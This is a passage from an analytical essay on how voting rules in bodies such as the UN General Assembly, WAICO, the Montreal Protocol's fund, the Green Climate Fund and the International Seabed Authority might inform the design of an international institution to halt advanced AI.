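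In 1985 the US Congress voted to cut the American contribution from 25% of the UN budget to 20% unless the UN weighted votes on the budget by contribution. The General Assembly kept equal votes, but in December 1986 it agreed that a committee that included the United States should first try to reach consensus on the budget. This gave the United States something close to a veto, though not a formal one. In December 2007 the United States forced a vote on the budget and lost 142 to 1.

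An institution that halts advanced AI would face the same pressure and have less time to resolve it. If a majority of small states voted for more inspectors and the United States withheld its share of the cost, the institution could not hire them until someone else paid.

### How few people a majority can represent

If all 193 members vote, a two-thirds majority requires 129 votes. By the UN's population estimates for 2024, the 129 least populous members have about 710 million people, or 9% of the world's population. India has roughly twice as many people and one vote.

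| Group of members | What it can do if every member votes | People | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 129 smallest | Pass an important question | 710 million | 9% |
| The 97 smallest | Pass any other question | 280 million | 3% |
| The 65 smallest | Block an important question | 77 million | 1% |
| The 7 largest | Neither pass nor block anything | 4.2 billion | 51% |

In practice, the 129 smallest members do not form a majority by themselves, because Israel would have to agree with Lebanon, and the Netherlands with Cuba. Most large majorities include several populous states. Equal votes are still hard to defend as democratic, because Tuvalu has the same vote as India, which has about 150,000 times as many people.

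The defence therefore has to rest on what states give up. Under a treaty that halts advanced AI, every government would give up the same legal rights, such as the right to keep foreign inspectors out, and a small state would give up as much sovereignty as a large one. This seems a good argument for an equal say in changing the treaty. It is a weaker argument for an equal say in sharing out benefits, because the number of people who need medicine or schools matters there.

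Weighting votes by population would not help the leading states much either. India would have the most votes, slightly ahead of China, and the United States would have 4%, about a quarter of its share in the IMF. The United States and China together would have 22%, too little to block even a decision that needed two-thirds. If a US government objects to equal votes because Tuvalu would have as many as the United States, it would presumably like population weights even less.

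### The vote on the AI panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly had to approve the panel's 40 members, and did so in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and the European allies of the United States voted in favour.

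The other 72 members cast no vote. Had the rule required two-thirds of all members, the panel would have fallen 12 votes short, although 98% of the votes for or against it were in favour. An assembly of nearly every state will always have many absent members, so a halt treaty that gives such an assembly a vote on urgent matters should count only the votes cast.

The majority's vote took effect. The experts, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, began three-year terms. They include two Americans, the most that the panel's rules allow from any country. Their first report was ready in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva that July. All 193 member states took part, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

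The American delegate had called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and the United States did not change its view after the vote. It sent working-level officials to Geneva, where a White House adviser spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. The vote did not oblige any government or company to give the panel data or follow its findings. The panel covers only civilian AI, and its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027.

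Equal votes worked here because the majority needed only 40 willing experts and a modest budget, which it could find without the United States. An institution that halts advanced AI would need to inspect American data centres, and the votes of 117 states cannot give its inspectors access.

Tanner and colleagues report the panel's estimate that the United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. With one vote per state, the other countries would have 99% of the votes. They could lower the ceiling on training as often as they liked, but the United States and China might ignore them.

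### The nuclear ban treaty

The most ambitious recent attempt by non-leading states to outvote the leading ones is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a conference to negotiate a ban. The conference could decide by vote if consensus failed, so no single state could block the treaty. On July 7, 2017, the conference adopted it by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention.

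None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, cast the only vote against, and Singapore abstained. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend ever to join. They argued that the ban ignored the security conditions that make deterrence necessary and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons entered into force in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it, and more than 70 have now joined. Its members may not make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, help anyone else do so, or host another country's. Most had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the ban matters mainly for its rules on hosting, assistance and threats. Members must also help people harmed by nuclear tests, which was a priority for countries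 such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty or given up its weapons since, and China's arsenal has more than doubled. This does not prove it had no effect, because nobody knows what governments would have done without the treaty. Its supporters expected it to work slowly, by making the weapons less respectable, and there are small signs that this has happened. In January 2018, for example, the Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons.

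Supporters often point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet the legal trade in these mines almost stopped. But in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia, began to leave. A norm that the great powers have not accepted may hold well until a member fears one of those powers.

If the General Assembly adopted a superintelligence ban in the same way, the ban would at first apply only in states where hardly anyone is building the technology. It would still be useful from the start, because a company trying to escape a ban at home would have far fewer places to go if 120 states refused to host large training runs.

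The majority could also have more leverage over AI than it had over nuclear weapons in 2017. The nuclear-armed states need almost nothing from the parties to the nuclear ban, but a majority that included the Netherlands and South Korea could slow AI development in both leading states by refusing to supply chipmaking machines and memory chips.

A weakness of this plan is that the states with the most leverage over chips are close to the United States. In 2017 the Netherlands voted against the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, and South Korea and Japan stayed away from the vote. Tanner and colleagues note that in June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. Most of the votes for a ban on advanced AI would probably come from states that have few chips to withhold.

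### Equal votes without a veto for everyone

Critics of "one state, one vote" often have in mind a large body that gets nothing done, and their usual example is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference has 65 members and is supposed to negotiate the world's main arms treaties, but it completed none between 1996 and 2025. This is due to its consensus rule rather than equal voting, since any member can block any decision, including the adoption of a programme of work.

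An institution can give its members equal votes without requiring unanimity. In the Assembly of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, each member had one vote and most decisions needed the agreement of every member present. The UN's founders kept equal votes in the General Assembly but dropped the unanimity requirement. MIRI's proposed council of the United States and China also combines equal votes with unanimity, but it has only two members.

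To see which of the two causes the harm, suppose each state has a 98% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others.

| Members | Chance that all agree | Chance that two-thirds agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 96% |
| 65 | 27% | Almost 100% |
| 193 | 2% | Almost 100% |

Adding members makes unanimity much less likely, but under the two-thirds rule it does not reduce the chance that a proposal this popular will pass. With only two members, the two-thirds rule requires both to agree. Real states do not decide independently, and a government that knows it can block a proposal may demand something in return for its consent, which makes unanimity even harder to reach.

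The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows a direct comparison of the two systems because it went through both. The Conference on Disarmament, where a single state can veto a decision, negotiated the treaty, but India blocked its adoption in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, and the Assembly adopted it that September by 158 votes to 3.

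But the treaty itself contains another veto, because it enters into force only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. Thirty years after the vote, nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. The United States and China signed but have not ratified, India never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A halt treaty could have the same flaw if it took effect only after every state with large data centres had ratified it.

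The test ban has been of some use even without legal force. Only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025, and an international network of several hundred stations now monitors for explosions. These stations can detect a test from abroad, but nobody can yet identify a training run in the same way without access to the data centre. A treaty without legal force would therefore do less for a halt on AI.

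Since 2009 Pakistan has used its veto in the Conference on Disarmament to block talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, because India has larger stocks and a freeze would make India's lead permanent. Many non-leading states could object to a freeze on AI chips for the same reason. Under majority rule Pakistan would have been outvoted and the talks could have begun, though it could still have refused to sign the treaty. The veto protected Pakistan but also stopped the other 64 members from negotiating even among themselves.

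A veto would be worth more to a small state than a vote if no other state had one, but a rule that gives Kenya a veto also gives one to the United States, China and every state that either of them can bribe or threaten.

### What non-leading states ask for now

In September 2026, leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America used the UN's annual meetings to demand more influence over the rules for AI, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of other countries' technology. She also objected to standards that these countries had too little part in writing.

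Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, noted that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, up from five delegations four years earlier. He asked who designs the technology, who gains from it, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. UN Secretary-General António Guterres compared AI to climate change and said that developing nations should have an equal voice on both.

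In July Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A seat could include a vote, as in the General Assembly, or allow only attendance, as it did for Ghana and Tunisia on the IAEA's board in 1961. Diplomats who quote Guterres in a negotiation over a halt should settle early whether they mean a seat with a vote.

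These speakers were not asking for a halt. Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means help with skills, infrastructure and institutions. Most other groups ranked safety first. Many of the governments that a halt institution would need as members therefore want more AI soon. If each had one vote, a majority might well support limits on superintelligence, which almost none of them could build, but would probably insist on generous access to the systems that remained legal.

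### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has responded to these demands with an organisation of its own. On July 16, 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is to promote cooperation on AI and help developing countries use it. By November, it had 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). None of them belongs to the G7, the group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States.

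SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* gives an earlier list of 37 members, with 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, cites an estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population. UN figures put the share closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of the members' people live in China. SESEC adds that most members have limited technical capabilities, so they may simply adopt Chinese standards.

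Analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Still, some members prefer to work with both sides. Kazakhstan signed the agreement in Shanghai only weeks after joining Pax Silica.

All members of WAICO take part in its governing Council. Under Article 7 of the agreement, at least two-thirds of the members must attend, and they must first try to reach consensus (Magliveras, 2026). If every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. No member, including China, has a veto.

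| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 26 | 18 |
| 193 | 129 | 129 | 86 |

The last two columns assume that nobody abstains. Magliveras gives the minimum for 29 members as 13 votes, but 13 out of 20 is only 65%, so a decision would take 14. With 38 members, 18 votes, less than half of the membership, could carry a decision at a thinly attended meeting.

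In a WAICO of 38 members, 13 could prevent a quorum by staying away, and the same number could defeat a proposal at a full meeting. Opponents therefore gain nothing by boycotting, unlike opponents in the book's council of fifteen.

The agreement enters into force after only three states have ratified it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on November 6, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month, as Казаков (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. WAICO could therefore begin work with only China, Russia and one other state as members. Magliveras warns that two members would then be a quorum and a single vote in favour could decide a matter. This could happen only if the other member abstained, since one vote out of two is less than two-thirds. Even so, the earliest members could set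 the rules of procedure and the first budget before most signatories joined.

China's acceptance of one vote in 38 at WAICO is the best recent evidence that a leading state will join an AI organisation in which small states can outvote it. But the agreement requires little of China. WAICO's tasks include training, matching suppliers with buyers, sharing open-source technology and coordinating standards. They exclude military AI and include nothing like inspections or a ceiling on training AI models. China also proposed the organisation, hosts it in Shanghai and has by far the most AI to offer the other members, so it can expect to win most arguments without a veto.

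Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually adopt binding rules without a new treaty. If the Council tried to impose a rule on China, China could leave on a year's notice, and the organisation would lose its host and most of its computing power. The other members would have to weigh that before voting.

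## Equal shares for donors and recipients in the ozone and climate funds

The World AI Cooperation Organization can give small states equal votes partly because it requires so little of its members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which requires much more, restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans, and pays poorer states to stop using them. Its 198 parties, more than the UN has members, have phased out 99.5% of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that spends the money, so neither group can outvote the other. Non-leading states might accept a halt on advanced AI more readily if they had the same control over what they received in return.

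### Ten votes out of fourteen

The Protocol gives special terms to "Article 5 parties", developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the chemicals it first controlled each year. There are 147 of them, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). They are the recipients of the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of complying with the treaty. If making refrigerators without CFCs costs a factory $3 million more, the fund can pay the $3 million but not the cost of the factory. The other parties are the fund's donors, although a few, mostly former Soviet republics, have paid little.

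A 14-member Executive Committee runs the fund. Donors and recipients each choose seven members and take turns chairing the committee, under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have two recipient seats each, and the seventh rotates. The committee decides what kinds of projects qualify and approves those that cost the fund more than $500,000. At its July 2026 meeting, it approved a $111 million package that included work in 93 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

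The committee must first try to reach consensus. If it fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members voting and a majority of each group. When all 14 vote, this means at least ten votes, including at least four from each group.

| Donors in favour | Recipients in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, because most recipients object |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
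| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, because it needs ten |

Four members of one group can therefore stop a decision that everyone else supports. If the opponents come from both groups, five are needed to stop it.

The separate majorities block only a few of the coalitions that meet the two-thirds rule, but they prevent the kind of bargain recipients fear most. The 14 members can form 16,384 possible coalitions, of which 1,471 have at least ten votes, and the separate majorities stop 70 of these. In each of the 70, one whole group votes with exactly three members of the other. For example, the seven donors could promise three recipients generous grants in return for their votes, and under a plain two-thirds rule they would win.

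### Tighter limits without ratification

All the parties together use the same voting rule to tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. Under Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, they must receive a proposal six months before the meeting and try to agree by consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, with a majority of each group. The new limit normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice of it, without ratification by any parliament, and binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

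The parties made such adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. After two rounds of adjustments, they had to end it almost entirely by 1996.

Adding a new chemical usually requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016, for example, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These chemicals replaced earlier refrigerants, and they do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. By November 2026, 176 parties had ratified the amendment and 22 had not, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

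In a halt treaty, lowering the ceiling on training would be an adjustment, while banning a kind of research the treaty did not mention would be an amendment. The original treaty should therefore list everything members may later need to restrict, even if the first limits are loose.

When all parties vote, the double majority protects only the donors. The European Union is a party but votes on behalf of its members, so there are 197 votes, 147 for recipients and 50 for donors. A two-thirds majority is 132, which the recipients could reach without any donors. The separate majority required among donors lets any 25 of them block an adjustment. Requiring a majority among recipients gives them no extra protection, because any 132 votes must include at least 82 of theirs, which is already more than half.

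The EU's 27 members are a majority of the donors, so they can block any adjustment if they vote together. The United States would need 24 other donors to vote with it to do the same. Two groups with equal power can therefore contain members with very unequal power, depending on how countries are grouped.

### What changed in London in 1990

Until 1990 the treaty weighted votes by how much of the chemicals each party used. An adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least half of total consumption. Rich countries used most of the world's CFCs, so by voting together they could block any adjustment.

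Weighting votes by CFC consumption would also have penalized the states that complied first. As rich countries gave up CFCs, they would have lost influence over the rules to states still using the chemicals. Likewise, if a halt institution weighted votes by computing capacity, a state that gave up its AI chips early would lose votes to states that kept theirs.

One voting rule from the old system would suit a halt better. Under the first version of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the 50% cut in CFCs would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A deadlock would therefore have let the cut go ahead.

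At their June 1990 meeting in London, the parties replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of the two groups and created the fund. Jakobeit (2004), in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, describes the fund's voting rule as a compromise between donors, which wanted votes in proportion to money, as in the IMF, and developing countries, which wanted one vote per country, as in the UN. Jakobeit adds that once the committee began work, both sides found their earlier worries hardly mattered.

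Recipients also gained leverage that does not depend on votes. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) makes their capacity to comply conditional on the promised money and technology. A recipient that cannot meet its obligations because this help is inadequate can notify the secretariat, and the other parties cannot begin non-compliance procedures against it until their next meeting has considered the case. This rule is reasonable for refrigerators, where a year's delay does limited damage, but it would be reckless in a halt on advanced AI because a state could cite a late payment to justify keeping inspectors out while it finished a training run.

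### Two other funds

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for work on climate, biodiversity and other environmental problems, began in 1991 under the World Bank's control. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025) recounts that developing countries objected to the Bank's weighted votes and won a new system in 1994. The GEF's Council has 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from former communist states. If the Council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs support from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that have given 60% of the money.

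The GEF now has 186 participants, according to the Global Environment Facility's *Organization*, so 112 must agree and 75 can block. Donors can also block if together they have given more than 40% of the money. On the ozone fund's committee, Belgium's vote counts as much as that of the United States, so a large donor would prefer the GEF's rule and a small donor would prefer the ozone fund's.

The Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, has 12 board members from donor countries and 12 from recipient countries. For years it could decide only by consensus, so any member had a veto. In 2017 Britain refused to back grants to Argentina and Paraguay, and in 2018 the United States, which had not paid $2 billion it had promised, blocked a Chinese project, according to Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*. At a July 2018 meeting,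 the board argued so long over procedure that it never discussed proposals worth nearly $1 billion, according to Down To Earth's *Despite growing demand for climate fund, nations fail to agree*.

A 2015 paper by the Green Climate Fund's staff, *Decision-making Procedures for the Board in the Absence of Consensus*, set out options for a voting rule, but the board did not adopt one until July 2019. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran held out longest, partly because recipients' interests differ more than donors' do. China's interests are far from Chad's, for example, so donors might find it easier to split the recipients than recipients would to split the donors.

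The Third World Network, which follows these talks from a developing-country viewpoint, reports that under the new rule a proposal passes with four-fifths of the votes cast, unless four or more members from the same side vote against it.

| | Ozone fund's committee | Green Climate Fund's board |
|---|---|---|
| Donor and recipient members | 7 and 7 | 12 and 12 |
| Votes needed if all vote | 10 | 20 |
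| Smallest blocking minority | 4 from one side, or 5 from both | 4 from one side, or 5 from both |
| Share of a side that can block | 57% | 33% |
| Share of coalitions that can pass a measure | 8.6% | 0.07% |

Four opposing members are a majority of either the donors or the recipients in the ozone fund, but only a third of either group in the climate fund. A halt institution with a larger council would be much easier to block if it copied the number four.

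### Decisions without votes

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have never taken a vote. They came close in July 2026, over a seat that two Eastern European states both wanted on the Implementation Committee, which examines parties that may have broken the rules. The dispute had delayed the end of the November 2025 meeting in Nairobi until late at night, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), and the parties left without settling it. At an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok, the secretariat warned that they might have to vote, but they approved the members by acclamation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Equal shares for donors and recipients did not prevent the dispute because it was unrelated to that division.

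According to Jakobeit, the GEF also took no votes in its first ten years under the new rules. Its voting procedure is cumbersome, and members prefer to reach consensus. As at the IMF, the rules still affect what members agree on without a vote. Here they help the recipients, whose group can block a project. Jakobeit warns that some developing countries' council members lack the staff and expertise to use this power well, particularly since officials settle many questions before the council meets.

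Consensus has produced weak decisions about monitoring. In 2025, scientists measuring HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere found that annual emissions were 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than countries' reports could explain. In November 2026 the parties encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked for more research, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade. An institution that halts advanced AI would be of little use if it responded this way to evidence of a secret data centre.

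The parties can be firmer with an isolated state. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade with other parties in HCFCs, another group of refrigerants. It was the first time they had imposed such a penalty.

Equal votes also cannot force donors to pay. Experts estimated that the ozone fund's recipients would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica. Donors, including the United States, Japan and the EU, wanted estimates based on what recipients actually consumed and spent, while China, Indonesia and others wanted the fund to meet the needs the experts identified. The parties settled on $695 million. Of this, $360 million was new money, less than 30% of the lower estimate, and the rest was left over from earlier years. The large sum left over supports the donors' view that the fund had more than it could spend, though the Environmental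 Investigation Agency attributes it to a lack of ambition in spending.

*GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a similar quarrel at the Green Climate Fund in the summer of 2026. Donors wanted to raise money from new sources, including companies and capital markets. France's board member complained that five countries supplied two-thirds of the fund's resources. Recipients answered that developed countries had a legal duty to pay and should not pass it to others. A small group negotiated a compromise that postponed the hardest questions, and the board still approved ten projects worth $369 million. But Britain had already halved its pledge, and recipients could not use their votes to protect the budget from that cut.

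In all these cases the default outcome favours donors, because without an agreement they give no new money. Recipients under an AI halt would have the same weakness unless the original treaty fixed the leading states' contributions or the recipients held something the leading states needed, such as chips.

### Exporters and importers

International commodity organisations used a version of this system long before the ozone fund. They began weighting votes after the First World War, and Forethought notes that exports and imports were an easy basis for the weights. Exporters and importers vote separately, so neither side can set the terms of trade alone.

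In a recent example, the 2026 International Cocoa Agreement divides 1,000 votes among exporting countries and another 1,000 among importing countries, according to the Chinese text published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body (*2026 年国际可可协定*, 2026). Each country's votes depend mainly on its average trade over three years, with a minimum of five votes and usually a maximum of 400. The council seeks consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of each side's votes, so a country with 400 can block it alone.

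If three or fewer members of one side cause a proposal to fail, the council must vote again within 48 hours. A few large members can still block it, but they must refuse a second time after facing the others' objections for up to two days. This would be useful in votes on a halt's budget, but in votes on inspections the delay could give a state time to move its chips.

Members also pay for the cocoa organisation in proportion to their votes. A country that gains votes pays more, which discourages it from exaggerating its trade.

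### How much equal shares explain

Almost every state has joined the Montreal Protocol, but equal votes may not have persuaded them, because they had other reasons to join. The treaty offered developing countries money and ten extra years to comply, and it banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with states that stayed outside. Chemical companies also developed affordable substitutes for CFCs, so countries could phase out CFCs and keep using refrigerators.

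Timing helps separate some of these explanations. The 1987 treaty already contained trade restrictions and the ten-year delay, yet China and India stayed out. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the London meeting added the fund and the separate majorities. So something in the London agreement probably mattered to them, although the substitutes were also improving in those years.

States seem to join these funds more for the money than for the votes. The IMF has 191 members even though its voting rules heavily favour lenders, so states will join a body that can help them financially without having an equal say in it. The GEF's voting rules changed greatly in 1994, and Tierney (2011) expected large changes in behaviour but did not find them. That study was an early draft, but its result is consistent with how rarely the GEF votes.

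The Kigali Amendment also suggests that equal votes are not enough. It uses the same fund and voting rule as the rest of the Protocol, but after ten years 22 parties have not ratified it. Its ban on trade with countries that have not ratified begins only in 2033, so they have had less reason to hurry. War and weak administration probably explain some of the delays too, since Libya, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are among the 22.

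Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals mattered a great deal to the Montreal Protocol. Aircraft makers still have no adequate replacement for halon 1301, which puts out fires in engines and cargo holds. The treaty bans new production for this purpose, but airlines still use recycled halon, and aircraft being built now will need it for at least 50 years. If refrigerators had been as hard to redesign, the Protocol might have had far fewer members or many more exceptions.

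Equal votes most likely helped by making the fund acceptable to both sides. Donors knew that recipients could not spend the money freely, and recipients knew that donors could not impose whatever conditions they liked. The fund then gave poor states a reason to join. Under an AI halt, equal votes over benefits would achieve little if the benefits were small.

### Donors and recipients in a halt

Countries would be harder to divide into two groups for an AI halt. In the 1980s the rich countries used most CFCs and could afford the transition, so the main users and the payers were the same countries. In AI, the United States is rich and a leader, China is a leader but has a much lower income per person, and the Netherlands is rich but has no frontier laboratory.

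China is a recipient under the Montreal Protocol. If a halt institution copied this classification, China, a leading AI state, would join Kenya and Bangladesh in the group meant to protect poorer states from the leaders. It would need only three allies among seven recipients to block a decision, and it might easily find them among countries that depend on its AI.

It would make more sense to define the donors as the states with the most computing power and the most legal AI to share, which would put China with the United States. The size of this group would then matter a great deal, because if those two were its only members, either could block a majority.

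| Members of the donor group | Opponents needed to block | Position of the leading states |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China | 1 | Each has a veto |
| United States, China, Netherlands | 2 | They can block together, but not alone |
| United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Netherlands, Germany, Britain | 4 | They need two allies |

If the donor group had only two members, each could veto any decision, as in MIRI's draft, whatever the recipients had won on their side. In a group of seven, the middle powers would often decide the outcome. The United States accepts such an arrangement in the ozone fund, but the fund's committee controls a few hundred million dollars a year and cannot send inspectors into American data centres.

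Middle powers might still object to being classed as donors. ASML sells tens of billions of euros of equipment a year, so under a strict halt the Netherlands could be paying for other countries' benefits while bearing one of the largest losses. If the fund compensated states for their losses, the way the ozone fund covers extra costs, Dutch and South Korean claims could exceed those of all the poorest members together. Chipmaking states might reasonably ask for their own group, which would require a system with more than two chambers, like the Seabed Authority's.

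The AI treaty would also need a rule for changing groups, since AI capacity can shift faster than national wealth. The ozone treaty's groups have barely changed in decades. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/19* (2025) lists Kuwait among the recipients' representatives for 2026 and Kazakhstan among the donors', although Kuwait is much richer per person. States have little reason to leave a group that receives money. Joining that group can also be political. In November 2025, the parties postponed a decision on whether Palestine counts as a recipient, and the United States and Israel expressed reservations.

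A halt institution could instead recalculate the groups every year from a three-year average, as the cocoa organisation does with its votes. It could use data from the chip register that members would already have to keep. A state that built large data centres would then become a donor without a vote. Its benefits could shrink gradually over several years, so that it had less reason to hide chips to stay below the donor threshold.

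A treaty halting advanced AI could not copy the ten-year delay that the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries. Those countries were allowed to increase their use of CFCs for a time because the ozone layer could tolerate small amounts from many places. If even one state kept the right to train larger models for ten years, companies would move there, and that could defeat the halt. Non-leading states would therefore have to accept the full restrictions from the first day, and they would have good reason to demand that the benefits begin then too.

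## Separate chambers in the International Seabed Authority

Chip-making states fit poorly into a fund split between donors and recipients, so an AI treaty might count their votes separately. The International Seabed Authority also counts votes separately, for four groups of states. It regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, where lumps of rock contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, these minerals are the common heritage of humankind. The Authority has 172 members, including China and the European Union but not the United States.

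### Five groups and four chambers

An Assembly of all members elects a 36-member Council, which makes most of the important decisions. Each Council member has one vote. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) divides the seats among five groups. Each of the first three groups forms a *chamber*, a set of states that share an interest and whose votes the Council counts separately. The developing states in the other two groups together form a fourth chamber. The members listed below are for 2026 and come from the International Seabed Authority's *The Council*.

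| Group | Seats | Members in 2026 | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | China, Italy, Japan, Russia | Consumers |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | France, Germany, India, South Korea | Investors |
| Major exporters from mines on land | 4 | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa | Exporters |
| Developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states | 6 | Bangladesh, Brazil, Jamaica, Lesotho, Nauru, Uganda | Developing states |
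| Regional seats | 18 | 14 developing states, Britain, Norway, Poland, Spain | Developing states for the 14, none for the other four |

Countries that export minerals mined on land have a chamber because seabed mining could lower the price of those minerals. Chip suppliers would be in a similar position under a halt, which could reduce their sales.

Many states qualify for more than one group. Before each election, the Authority's staff publish a list showing which groups each state qualifies for, such as the *Indicative list of member states of the ISA* (2026). A state may represent only one group at a time, and the choice affects its power. India has a quarter of the votes in the investors' chamber, but it would have about a twentieth of the votes in the developing states' chamber. States also trade seats. In 2027 the Netherlands will hold a regional seat that belongs to no chamber, and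 it will then borrow investors' seats from France in 2028 and Germany in 2029.

### How few states can block

The Council must first try to reach consensus. If it cannot, a decision on a matter of substance needs the support of two-thirds of those voting and must not be "opposed by a majority in any one of the chambers", according to its rules of procedure (International Seabed Authority (2022)).

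If all 36 members vote, a measure needs 24 votes, so any 13 members can block it. But three members are enough if they belong to the same four-member chamber. For example, China, Japan and Russia could block a measure that the other 33 members supported. The developing states' chamber has 20 members, so 11 of them must object to block a measure, only two fewer than the 13 needed without chambers. Counting votes by chamber therefore adds much more power to the small chambers than to the large one.

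A chamber that splits two against two does not block a decision, so Forethought's description of the rule, that a majority of every chamber must be in favour, is slightly too strict. The chambers still stop about a quarter of the possible coalitions that reach two-thirds, compared with a twentieth in the ozone fund's committee.

The Council instead needs consensus for the most contentious decisions, meaning that no member formally objects. These include adopting mining regulations, proposing how to share the profits, and protecting exporters of minerals mined on land from falling prices.

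By contrast, once a commission of experts recommends a mining plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council does not decide in time, normally 60 days, the plan is approved. Two of the four investors could therefore save a plan that the other 34 members opposed, because the remaining two investors would not be a majority of their chamber. The 1982 text, in IMOA's *Section 4. The Authority*, favoured miners even more. It let the Council reject a recommended plan only by consensus among members other than the states behind the application.

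| Decision | Rule | Fewest members that can prevent it if all vote |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt mining regulations | Consensus | 1 |
| Reject a mining plan that the experts recommend | Two-thirds, and a majority of every chamber | 2 |
| Most other matters of substance | Two-thirds, and no chamber with a majority opposed | 3 |
| Procedure | Simple majority | 18 |

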